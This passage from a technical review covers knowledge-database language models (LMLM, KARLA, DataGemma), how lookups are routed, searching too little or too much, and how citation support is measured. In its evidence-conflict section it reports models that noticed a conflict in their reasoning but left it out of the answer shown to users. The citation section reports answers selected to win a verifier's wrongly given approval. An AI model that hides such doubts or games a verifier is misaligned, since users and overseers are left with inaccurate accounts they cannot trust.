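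Ordinary retrieval does better than an LMLM in one of the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-2, an older model with 355 million weights, the four best-matching Wikipedia articles for each question and compared it with an LMLM of the same design.

| Model (355 million weights) | FActScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 15.2 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-2 with retrieved articles | 20.1 | 75.8 | 37.5 |
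| LMLM with its database | 23.9 | 58.7 | 52.0 |

They attribute retrieval's lead on T-REx to the test's statements, which come word for word from Wikipedia, so a search of Wikipedia finds the right passage nearly every time. The comparison isn't quite even, because the GPT-2 in the table is the publicly available model, while the LMLM was trained for eight passes over Wikipedia. A standard model with that same training scored 44.9% on T-REx without retrieval. Giving that model the retrieved articles would have been a fairer test, and might have narrowed the LMLM's lead on the other two measures.

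Developers who use a database must also decide how many facts to move out of the weights. Zhao and colleagues ranked facts by how much a lookup helped the model predict them. Rare, specific facts ranked near the top, and facts that a standard model learns easily ranked near the bottom. They then trained models with different shares of the ranked facts in the database. As more facts were moved there, the models predicted text better and scored higher on FActScore, with no loss on general language tests. These results apply only to facts that fit into a triple, in models that are tiny by current standards. The lookups also add tokens to every training run and every answer.

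*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor that goes further on factual recall, replaces the written query with a vector, a list of numbers that the model learns to produce. Its model with 360 million weights predicts text better than models trained on 40 times as much data. On SimpleQA-verified, a set of short factual questions, it performs about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both are far from the newest models, but a model this small could not match them from its weights alone. Vector queries have a drawback for oversight because users can't read them. A system that uses written queries can print "city of Springfield, unemployment rate, 2025" beside an answer for the user to check.

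### Teaching an existing model to query

LMLM produces a new model and a new database together. A hospital or statistics office that already has a database would rather connect it to an existing model, and *KARLA* describes a way to do that. Crespin and colleagues connect four open Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, to either YAGO or PrimeKG, a biomedical knowledge graph with 4 million facts.

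Each relation in the graph gets a new token in the model's vocabulary, which adds 99 tokens for YAGO and 18 for PrimeKG. To look up a birthplace, the model writes the birthplace token and then the subject's name between two markers. The software pauses the model and finds ten entities with similar names or descriptions, and a small language model uses the context to choose which one the name refers to. If the graph has a matching fact, the software inserts the object with a short description. Otherwise, it inserts a failure token and the model completes the sentence from its weights, which is called fallback.

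Crespin and colleagues generate the training text from the graph. They sample facts so that every relation appears between 1,000 and 2,000 times, however rare it is in the graph. GPT-5 mini writes an encyclopedia-style paragraph from up to seven facts about one subject and tags each object with its relation. A program then checks that every sampled relation appears and that every tagged object matches the graph exactly. The training loss excludes values from the graph, as in an LMLM. The failure token replaces the value in a random 10% of lookups, so that the model learns to continue without a value.

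The table shows results for the version with 4 billion weights. In graph retrieval, the software puts every fact directly linked to the entity into the model's input, and the model answers from those facts. The last column shows the average number of claims per biography.

| Setup | PopQA | FActScore | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no database | 23.4 | 24.2 | 39.1 |
| Graph retrieval | 56.2 | 56.8 | 32.9 |
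| KARLA | 80.9 | 58.9 | 41.2 |
| KARLA, every lookup fails | 24.7 | 33.8 | 39.5 |
| KARLA, no entity descriptions in the prompt | 67.0 | 39.1 | 40.3 |

On PopQA, most of the gain comes from the values in the database, since accuracy falls almost to the base model's level when every lookup fails. The task was somewhat easier than real use because Crespin and colleagues had replaced ambiguous names in the questions with exact Wikipedia titles. Before the model starts writing, the software also adds a short description to each entity in the prompt, and removing these descriptions lowers the score by 14 points on PopQA and almost 20 on FActScore. Crespin and colleagues think that a description helps the model choose useful lookups. A description may also contain a fact the model needs, such as a person's occupation, so that claim would not depend on a lookup.

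KARLA's advantage over graph retrieval is much less certain in long answers. Crespin and colleagues report that KARLA beats graph retrieval on both tests, but on FActScore only the 4-billion version does. Graph retrieval scores slightly higher at the other three sizes. KARLA's biographies do contain more claims. At 4 billion weights, about 24 claims per biography are supported, compared with about 19 for graph retrieval, so a user learns more from KARLA at a similar error rate.

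Even the smallest KARLA model, with 0.6 billion weights, scores 53.0 on FActScore, compared with 31.9 for the LMLM with 382 million weights. (The comparison table in *KARLA* mistakenly lists the 31.9 for a model with 774 million weights.) Two likely reasons are that KARLA gets its language ability from Qwen3 and that people curate its database, YAGO, while an automatic annotator built the LMLM's database from Wikipedia.

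The remaining errors often come from the query. On held-out text, the 4-billion-parameter model's queries had the right subject 99.7% of the time but the expected relation only 91.2% of the time. With PrimeKG's 18 relations, they had the expected relation 97.8% of the time. Some mismatches may be harmless, because several relations can suit the same sentence, but others would return a true record that answers a different question, such as a person's place of death in a sentence about where she was born.

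### When the database is wrong

A system can score well even if the database didn't determine its answers, because the weights may contain the same facts. Crespin and colleagues tested which source determined the answers by changing the database. They chose 400 entities, from obscure to famous, and gave each one all the facts of another entity of the same type. Bulgaria, for example, received Slovakia's leader, population and date of creation. They then asked 1,072 questions and counted an answer as correct if it matched the altered database.

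KARLA's answers matched the altered facts 96.1% of the time without any retraining. Models that had to learn these facts through further training needed hundreds of steps to approach acceptable accuracy. Graph retrieval, using the same 4-billion-parameter base model, reached 87.3%. It scored 89.1% on the least-known quarter of the entities but only 77.8% on the best-known quarter, where KARLA scored 95.6%. Crespin and colleagues attribute the fall to how strongly the model has memorised facts about famous entities. When asked what the people of Bulgaria are called, the graph retrieval model wrote "Bulgarians", although its input contained a transliterated Arabic word for Slovaks. When asked when Bulgaria was created, it wrote 1 January 1946, although its input contained 1 January 1993. The date it wrote matches neither the altered record nor the country's real history.

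This is strong evidence for KARLA's design for an operator who needs to update facts. When Bulgaria gets a new leader, one edit changes nearly every answer, and the operator knows that the answer came from the record. But every fact in the altered entries was taken from somewhere else, so 96.1% is also the rate at which KARLA repeated a corrupted database. The test counted "Bulgarians" as an error, even though it is the correct name for people from Bulgaria. A model that follows its database will repeat the database's mistakes, because the lookup cannot distinguish a legitimate update from a typing error or sabotage.

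It seems better for the answer to follow the database record, with the weights used to flag possible errors, than to let the weights override the record. The weights are most likely to override it for famous entities, where they are often right about settled facts but quickly become outdated by news. They can also produce a third value, as they did with 1946, which no editor can trace or fix. An operator could ask the model the same question with and without the database, and send disagreements about well-known entities to an editor. This check would be nearly useless for obscure entities, since the base model answers only 23.4% of PopQA correctly and its answers would differ from correct records most of the time.

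### What a single lookup leaves out

A KARLA query names a subject and a relation and returns one object. If several objects are valid, the software picks one at random. This is harmless in a biography, where "Elvis Presley won the" can continue with any award he won, but it would cause errors with figures that change over time. Suppose a graph listed ten years of unemployment rates for Springfield under a single relation. Because the query can't specify a year, a random pick would return a real Springfield rate for the wrong year nine times out of ten, and a verifier that compared only the city and the number would approve it.

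Giving each year's measurement its own entry would solve this, but the model would then have to find the right entry before reading its value, and Crespin and colleagues leave such chains of lookups to future work. (Google built its DataGemma models to query a store of public statistics, where each figure comes with a place and a date.) The claim that Springfield's rate is the lowest in the state is even harder to handle, because the model would have to look up every city's rate and compare them.

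The list of relations is also closed. Because each relation is a single token, the model cannot query one that the graph lacks. In a variant that spelled relations out in ordinary words, up to 10.9% of lookups used a relation that did not exist. However, adding a relation to the closed list requires more training. With 100 training examples per relation, the model's queries were almost never right, and accuracy rose sharply only at 500. An editor at the statistics office could add a new city to the database in a minute, but if the office began to publish a new measure, such as the share of workers with part-time jobs, somebody would have to train the model again before it could use that measure in an answer. This fits the theorem about lookups, in which the size of the model depends on the number of attributes and not on the number of names.

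LMLMs and KARLA handle failed lookups differently. Zhao and colleagues present a failed lookup in an LMLM as a detectable signal that a question is outside the database's scope. KARLA also produces a signal, the failure token, but the model then finishes the sentence from its weights. Operators can use the log to tell these claims from those that came from the graph, but users can't unless the interface marks them. When every lookup failed, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 24.7% of PopQA correctly, so roughly three in four fallback answers about obscure entities would be wrong. Developers could instead train the model to write, after a failure token, that the database has no record.

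## Deciding which claims to look up

A database can only correct a claim if the system consults it. The router is whatever part of the system decides whether and where to look up each claim. It can be a separate program, but in KARLA and many other systems the generator does the routing, by writing a query or continuing without one. Routing is itself a factual judgement. Writing Springfield's unemployment rate from the weights is the right choice only if the weights hold the current figure, and the router can be wrong about whether they do.

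*Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides routing into three decisions: when to ask an outside source, which source to ask, and what query to send. For Springfield, the system has to decide to look up the rate, choose the statistics office's table over a newspaper, and ask for the city's yearly average instead of the metropolitan area's December figure. If the system skips a lookup it needed, the log has no entry for it. A poor source can give a wrong figure with a genuine citation, and a poor query can return a true record that answers a different question.

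Radhakrishnan and colleagues also place the decisions in different parts of the system. They train the model to identify when a query is needed, but would keep the choice of source outside the model because the set of sources is large and keeps changing. The model writes its queries in ordinary language, so it doesn't have to learn the format of every database.

### How routers decide

The simplest method is to train the generator to write a trigger token that starts a lookup, as in KARLA. A lookup then happens whenever the trigger is the most likely next token. Another method is to set a confidence threshold, so that the software runs a search whenever the model's probability for its answer falls below, say, 80%.

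A confidence threshold helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which may not be true for outdated facts. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes four models that sometimes name a former office-holder even though their weights also contain the current one. Putting a date in front of the question recovered the newer answer in 61–81% of these cases, but the paper's method for detecting such cases was close to chance on new subjects. Designers should probably require a lookup for every claim about something that changes, such as office-holders and monthly statistics, however confident the model is.

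Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, combined a trigger token with an adjustable threshold. Their generator writes four kinds of "reflection tokens" among its ordinary words. Before each sentence, a retrieval token indicates whether to fetch passages. If it is "yes", the model works through several passages in parallel. For each one it writes a token for whether the passage is relevant, a candidate sentence, a token for whether the passage supports that sentence fully, partly or not at all, and a usefulness score from 1 to 5. The software then scores each candidate sentence $y_t$ by

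$$p(y_t\mid x,d,y_{<t})+\sum_{G} w^{G}s_t^{G}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $d$ the passage and $y_{<t}$ the text so far. For each kind of judgement $G$ (relevance, support or usefulness), $s_t^G$ is the probability of the most favourable token and $w^G$ is a weight that the operator sets. The operator can also choose how probable "yes" must be, relative to the other retrieval tokens, before the system retrieves. A news service might set this threshold low, and a tool for writing fiction might set it high.

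The retrieval tokens in the training text came from a critic model trained to imitate GPT-4's judgments of whether outside documents would improve a response. Those judgments didn't depend on what the generator had learned, so the router could learn which questions usually need a search but not which ones the generator would get wrong. Because the same weights are used to decide when to search, write the response and check it, a factual error in them can affect all three steps.

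Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Memories*, route every token separately. Their system mixes predictions from a frozen language model and two added neural networks, called memories, which learned to imitate retrieval:

$$p_{\text{core}}(y_t\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_{m}\pi_m(t)\,p_m(y_t\mid x_{\le t})$$

Here $p_m$ is the prediction from source $m$, and a small router network sets the weights $\pi_m(t)$. The router's inputs are the spread of the language model's probabilities, the gap between its two most likely tokens, and how much its predictions differ from each memory's. The memories improve accuracy, but like the language model they consist of learned parameters, so an editor can't open one and correct a fact.

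Lu and colleagues keep new facts outside the router, in a separate store of questions and answers. When they added the store to the mixture as a fourth source, it raised scores on three tests by only 0.75 to 1.23 points. The router had trained while the store was empty or sparse, and had learned to give it little weight. The same store raised scores by 7.87 to 8.86 points when a separate gate accepted or rejected one retrieved fact per question. The gate's decision depends on how well the stored question matches the user's and how much probability the rest of the system assigns to the stored answer. If the gate accepts the fact, the system copies the answer exactly.

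Lu and colleagues then stored 200 facts that each of two models had got wrong. Accuracy on questions about those facts rose from 0.5% to at least 99.5%, although the test repeated the stored questions word for word. On 400 questions whose answers were not in the store, the gate let through one harmful mistake, in which "May 11, 2018" from an unrelated record replaced a film's correct release year, 2017. Lu and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more likely as the store grows. An operator who adds many records should therefore test the routing again, even if every new record is correct.

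### Where DataGemma's errors came from

DataGemma, a set of experimental models Google released in 2024, comes with an unusually clear breakdown of errors by component. The models query Data Commons, a Google knowledge graph with more than 250 billion data points from census bureaus, UN agencies and similar bodies.

In the interleaved version, the model writes its answer as usual but attaches a question to each statistic. Chen and Ramaswami (2024), in *Grounding AI in reality with a little help from Data Commons*, give the example of a model that writes "39 million" with the question "What is the population of California?" A separate interface turns the question into a database query by identifying the place, the statistic and the type of request, such as a ranking. Radhakrishnan and colleagues then compared the returned value with the model's own number. The percentages in the table are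 out of the statistics that Data Commons returned, 366 for the smaller model and 114 for the larger.

| Outcome | 7 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Database value right | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| Model's own number right | 4.9 | 16.7 |
| Both right | 2.2 | 9.7 |
| Both wrong | 32.5 | 27.2 |
| Error from the interface's reply | 26.5 | 21.1 |
| Error from the model's question | 7.1 | 7.0 |

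The database value was the better choice, since only the database was right in 49–56% of cases and only the model was right in 3–7%. Chen and Ramaswami describe software that replaces the model's number with the retrieved one, which would discard a correct number when only the model was right. The version in the paper shows both numbers, so the user has to choose between them.

Most of the errors came from the step between the model's question and the database, Data Commons. The models' questions were usually relevant, but the interface often returned a loosely related statistic when returning nothing would have been safer. In many cases it did so because Data Commons lacked the right statistic. The paper reports that only 23–24% of the models' questions got any reply, though the counts in its tables work out to 46% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. Questions most often went unanswered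 because Data Commons had no relevant dataset.

In the retrieval version, a DataGemma model first turns the user's question into several smaller ones. Data Commons returns whole tables, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, uses them to write the answer. About 99% of the statistics it quoted were accurate, but the evaluators checked them against the retrieved tables, so a figure copied from the wrong table would have counted as accurate. Only 72–76% of the inferences drawn from those statistics were accurate. Some were false, such as a list of the top five countries with one missing. Others went beyond the data, like the claim that a median age of 35 indicates many young professionals and families. The ranking and the cause in the Springfield answer are also inferences, and looking up the rate doesn't verify them.

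These results come from 101 questions that the team wrote by hand, and the team did much of the evaluation itself. The models are also old, and a current model's own numbers would probably be right more often.

AI agents can now query Data Commons in several steps. In September 2025, Google introduced a server for this that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. *Announcing the Data Commons Gemini CLI extension* (Moscoe, Shah and Betts, 2025), published that December, described an add-on that lets users compare Data Commons figures with Google Search results. *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026) announced a free hosted version of the server in February. With the six tools listed in Data Commons' *Query data interactively with an AI agent*, an agent can find out which statistics exist for a place, and check their sources and dates,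 before it requests any values. This should help with the near-misses that DataGemma received. One tool returns a statistic for every place of a given type within a larger area, which is needed to check a claim about the lowest rate in the state. The service doesn't support events, so it couldn't confirm that the battery plant opened. Data Commons also advises users to double-check what their agents tell them.

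### Searching too little and too much

Whether a model needs to search depends on what that model knows. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 817 factual questions, asking each question ten times without tools. They counted a search as necessary if the model failed at least once, a strict standard under which a model that was right nine times out of ten still needed to search. They then recorded whether each model called a search tool when it had one. The models chose wrongly on 30.8–41.8% of the questions. By their counts, the models didn't search on 57–74% of the questions where they needed to, and searched on 17–34% of those where they didn't need to.

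Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity. In most of the mismatches, the activity correctly indicated whether a tool was necessary, but the model didn't act accordingly. A router that reads this activity might therefore do better than one that waits for the model to write a call. However, the signal was weaker for factual questions than for arithmetic, so this approach is less promising for facts.

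More capable models also make needless tool calls. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, mainly studied mathematics. On easy problems, access to tools lowered the average accuracy of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, from 93.2% to 86.4%. On hard problems, it raised accuracy from 16.4% to 46.0%. Several models used tools no less often on problems they were better able to solve without them. Part of the cause is training that rewards only a correct final answer and doesn't penalize needless calls. When Zeng and colleagues also rewarded efficiency, two models made 61% and 67% fewer calls without losing accuracy.

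In these studies, a lookup is "needless" if the model would have been right without it. Such a lookup can still be worthwhile when the claim should rest on a record, because the record may change. For example, a statistics office may revise a figure next month.

Some searches do harm, though. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models correctly declined only 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%. They did worst on questions with missing details, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. With search, they recognised the problem only 22% of the time. A search for "Springfield" will usually find some Springfield, so the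 system should first ask the user which one she means.

A tool can interfere with a model's answers even when the model doesn't use it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models easy questions along with a related tool that couldn't answer them. For example, they asked which planet is closest to the Sun while offering a tool for looking up astronomical data. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without tools, but only 63.5% with a tool available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it used the tool for fewer than one question in twelve. It could identify an anemometer without tools, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast still answered everything. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope recovered most of the lost answers,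 but it also made the models use the tool somewhat less when they needed it.

### When the evidence falls short

After a search, the system has to decide whether the results are enough to answer from. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question, even if the text is wrong. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Unlike entailment, this test doesn't need a proposed answer, so a system can apply it before the generator writes anything.

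Joren and colleagues found that when the text was insufficient, the strongest models of 2024 often answered wrongly instead of declining. But the models also answered correctly in 35–62% of such cases, sometimes because their weights contained the missing information. A rule that blocks every answer without sufficient text would also block these correct answers.

Some passages support only a less specific answer. *CLADE* (2026) studies accurate passages that name a broader category than the question asks for, such as a family of diseases instead of one disease. In free-text answers, no model gave the exact answer from such a passage. Similarly, a report that Springfield's unemployment "fell below 5%" can't support a figure of 4.1%, but the system can still say that unemployment fell below 5%.

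Telling a model to decline when the evidence is missing has had very mixed results. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) reports on 12 models, with 135 million to 32 billion weights, that were told to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They still answered 40.0–99.3% of the questions with insufficient documents and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient ones.

A similar instruction worked much better in Mohammadi's *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026). In this pilot study, two models received reference material that covered some or all parts of a three-part question. With no instruction about gaps, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and admit gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%. The short, tidy reference texts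 may have made gaps easier to notice than in a pile of search results. The study has only 30 cases, all by one author.

Even with the instruction, the models sometimes overstated the material. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, 2% and 8% of the covered parts contained an added unsupported claim, compared with 17% and 19% with a stronger judge.

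### When the evidence contradicts the weights

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five recent models on health, psychology and economics questions that every model usually answered correctly without help. The researchers gave the models persuasive documents, written by another model, that argued for wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, the models mostly adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict between the document and the model's own knowledge. When a response mentioned the conflict, the model was much more likely to keep the correct answer.

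Plausible errors were the hardest to catch. When Luo and colleagues put the documents into realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. In the multiple-choice test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer shown to the user. Telling models to abstain may not help. Setiawan's *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages where a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one. According to Mohammadi's summary, telling these models to abstain worked when the passages lacked the answer but failed when they contained a false one.

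In the changed-database test, KARLA's developers counted the same deference to outside evidence as a success. The cases differ because an operator maintains a curated database, while a document from the open web may be unchecked. The rule for resolving conflicts should therefore depend on the source, and the router is well placed to apply it because it chose the source. A curated record can override the weights, as in KARLA. When an unvetted document conflicts with the weights, the answer should mention the disagreement and, if possible, the router should consult another source.

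### After a failed lookup

An empty result can mean that no record exists or that the query was bad. In DataGemma's interleaved version, 30–37% of all queries failed because the dataset was missing, and another 6–19% failed because the interface could not interpret the question. It makes sense to rephrase the query or check which statistics the store holds before concluding that no record exists.

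If there is still no record, the system can fall back on the weights without telling the user, fall back and mark the claim as unverified, or decline to answer. Mixture-of-Memories falls back silently when its gate rejects a fact, and KARLA does the same after a failure token, as far as the user can see.

Declining has a drawback too, since the model may have been able to answer correctly. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model instructed to answer only from the retrieved text. Given true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. It could correctly state that Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but after a poor retrieval it replied "Not enough information".

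Whether a model should fall back on its weights depends on how often they give the right answer for that kind of claim. The scoring rule with a 75% threshold gives one point for a right answer and deducts three for a wrong one. Under this rule, a model that is right 84% of the time gains 36 points by answering 100 questions, while one that is right 25% of the time, about KARLA's rate on obscure facts without its database, loses 200.

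A marked fallback therefore suits settled, widely known facts, while declining is better for rare or changing ones. A silent fallback is hard to justify for either, because the router had already flagged the claim for lookup and the user should know that the lookup failed. The mark should be on the claim itself, since a general warning at the end doesn't show which figure to doubt. For Springfield's rate, the system should decline and offer the nearest record it has: "The statistics office's table has no 2025 figure for the city. The 2024 average was 4.6%."

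## What a citation shows and how support is measured

When a lookup succeeds, most systems attach a citation to the claim, usually a link or a numbered reference. A reader will probably assume that the cited page supports the claim. Checking whether it does requires a definition of support clear enough that two people checking the same claim will usually agree.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A system gives a statement $s$ and points to a part $P$ of a collection of sources, such as a paragraph or a table row. The statement is attributable to $P$ if an ordinary listener would affirm "According to $P$, $s$" with whatever level of confidence the evaluator chooses. If the statistics office's table lists Springfield's 2025 unemployment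 rate as 4.1%, then "According to the table, Springfield's unemployment rate was 4.1% in 2025" is correct, and the table supports the claim.

Many sentences can't be tested without their context. A reader who sees only "It was 4.1%" can't tell what "it" refers to. Rashkin and colleagues therefore test a paraphrase, called an explicature, that adds what the conversation supplied, which in this example is the city, the measure and the year. A sentence that nobody can interpret fails. In their experiments, raters first judged whether they understood the system's output without seeing the source, because they might otherwise have used the source to fill in missing context. They then read the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the output. The output failed if even one detail was wrong, the wording was misleading or important context had been lost.

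The test allows some inference, so raters can disagree. A source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes, but only for a rater who knows that those films make up the trilogy.

AIS doesn't assess the quality of a source or the truth of a claim, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to other measures. "According to the mayor's speech, the battery plant brought unemployment down" is true, so the causal claim passes when the system cites the speech, however little evidence the mayor has. A newspaper article that only quotes the mayor would fail as a source, because the newspaper doesn't itself make the claim.

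### Truth, reliability and working links

A claim can be false even when its source supports it, as when a system copies a rate from an outdated table. If a system gives Springfield's correct rate and cites the city's tourism page, the claim is true but unsupported, and the user can't confirm the rate from the citation.

The reliability of sources must be measured separately. In one study covered by the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), 71.4–86.3% of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. In another, a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 web pages as AI-generated, though such detectors make mistakes. Even a careful source may need a warning. If the battery company paid for a study of its plant's effect on unemployment, the study could support the causal claim, but an answer that left out the payment would mislead the user. *Claim-Gated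 Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) proposes a check for such omissions. The paper's tests show only that the software follows its own rules, and don't measure how common these omissions are.

A working link is the weakest evidence that a citation supports a claim. Links to invented pages have become rare in the major chatbots. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) classified only 1–2% of cited addresses as hallucinated. But a real page on the right topic may not contain the claim. A full check would trace the claim to its citation and the citation to a passage, then assess the source. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark does all of this.

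### Citation recall and precision

An answer with many claims and citations needs a summary score. Most current measures descend from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built to score citations automatically. ALCE treats each sentence as one statement $s_i$ with a set of cited passages $C_i$. A language model trained to judge entailment acts as the verifier: $\phi(P,s)$ is 1 if passage $P$ entails statement $s$, and 0 otherwise. The recall of a statement is

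$$\text{recall}(s_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } C_i\neq\varnothing \text{ and } \phi(\text{concat}(C_i),\,s_i)=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\text{concat}(C_i)$ joins all the cited passages into one text. Citation recall is the average over all statements.

Citation precision looks for citations that add nothing. A citation $c_{ij}$ is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement by itself and the other citations support it without help:

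$$\phi(c_{ij},s_i)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(\text{concat}(C_i\setminus\{c_{ij}\}),\,s_i)=1$$

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. Precision is the average score over all citations. If two sources each support the whole statement, both score 1, because Gao and colleagues didn't want to penalise a writer for giving extra evidence.

Take an invented answer with four claims and five citations:

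| Claim | Cited sources |
|---|---|
| 1. Springfield's unemployment rate was 4.1% in 2025. | The 2025 table; a news story about the battery plant's opening |
| 2. Springfield's rate was half a point lower in 2025 than in 2024. | The 2025 table; the 2024 table |
| 3. Springfield's 2025 rate was the lowest in the state. | A report on ten of the state's sixty cities |
| 4. A battery plant opened in Springfield in March. | None |

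The 2025 table supports claim 1, so the claim's recall is 1. The news story doesn't give the rate, and the table is enough without it, so the story is an irrelevant citation. Neither table supports claim 2 alone, but together they do, so both citations count. The report on ten cities can't support claim 3, so both the claim and its citation score 0. Claim 4 scores 0 because it has no citation, although the news story cited for claim 1 would support it.

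$$\text{citation recall}=\tfrac{1+1+0+0}{4}=50\%\qquad \text{citation precision}=\tfrac{1+0+1+1+0}{5}=60\%$$

If the cited 2025 table is outdated, claim 1 is false but still gets full marks.

The scores also favor vague claims. "Unemployment in Springfield was below 10% in 2025" is easier to support than a claim that it was 4.1%, but much less useful. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme version of this problem, a system that returns the best-matching passage as its answer and cites that same passage. It got nearly perfect citation scores. ALCE detects the problem only because it also scores the answer's fluency and correctness.

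A system can score higher than another on correctness but lower on support. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of using the 2023 version of ChatGPT on ELI5, a set of questions that require long explanations. With five retrieved passages in its input, the model scored 12.0 for correctness and 51.1 for citation recall. When it answered from its weights and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, correctness rose to 18.6 and citation recall fell to 15.5. An operator who compared only citation recall would have chosen the less correct system.

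Gao and colleagues' verifier agreed with human raters 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Agreement was lower on precision partly because the verifier can't detect partial support, which the human raters credited. If claim 2 had also cited an article describing the whole fall from 4.6% to 4.1%, ALCE would have marked both tables as irrelevant, though each confirms part of the claim.

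A verifier's mistakes matter more when a system optimises for the verifier's approval. Gao and colleagues had a model write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall score. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points but the human score by only 4.6. Some of the apparent gain came from choosing answers that the verifier wrongly approved.

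Scoring whole sentences also gives no credit for partial support. "Springfield's unemployment rate was 4.1% in 2025, the lowest in the state, because a battery plant opened" gets a recall of 0 if the source supports the rate but not the cause. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes later methods that split sentences into smaller claims before scoring them. Some of these methods also use a general-purpose language model as the judge instead of an entailment model.

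### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of claim-by-claim check to research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They gave 14 models questions from two research benchmarks and told them to cite sources in a fixed format. An ordinary software parser, not a language model, extracted each claim with its citations. The system then fetched the cited pages and scored each claim-citation pair on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether it supported the claim's facts. Language models judged the last two. The paper calls the last score factual accuracy, but it measures support, because the judge compares the claim with the cited page.

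The table shows seven of the 14 models, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Link works | Page relevant | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

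For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 39% to 77%. A user who clicks a few links and glances at the headlines would notice very few of the unsupported claims.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. More searching was associated with less support, although at every setting at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant.

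| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, % supported | 78.6 | 45.9 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, % supported | 80.0 | 74.4 | 69.2 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 58.7 | 57.9 |

The paper attributes the decline to information overload, meaning a model with more sources is more likely to mix them up. That is plausible, but a model that searches more may also write longer reports with more detailed claims, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The paper also gives no sample sizes for this test. About 53 points of GPT-5.4's 62-point fall came in the first and last steps, with little change in between, so its curve may depend on a small number of reports. The steadier decline for Claude Opus 4.6 seems more trustworthy.

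Giving a model more text from each source may improve citation support, even if adding more sources doesn't. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested a model small enough to run on a laptop. When the model received 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400, the share of cited claims supported by their sources rose from 45% to 58%.

Several choices in *Cited but Not Verified* affect the scores. For example, the parser assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences. Suppose three sentences say that Springfield lies on a river, that a plant opened there and that the unemployment rate was 4.1%, and the last ends with a link to a table of unemployment rates. The table must support all three sentences, and the first two fail. This is fair if the writer meant the citation to cover the whole paragraph, but it penalises a writer who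 meant to cite only the last sentence.

The parser also pairs a claim with each of its citations separately, so a claim that needs two sources together, like the half-point fall in the earlier example, can be judged unsupported by each of them.

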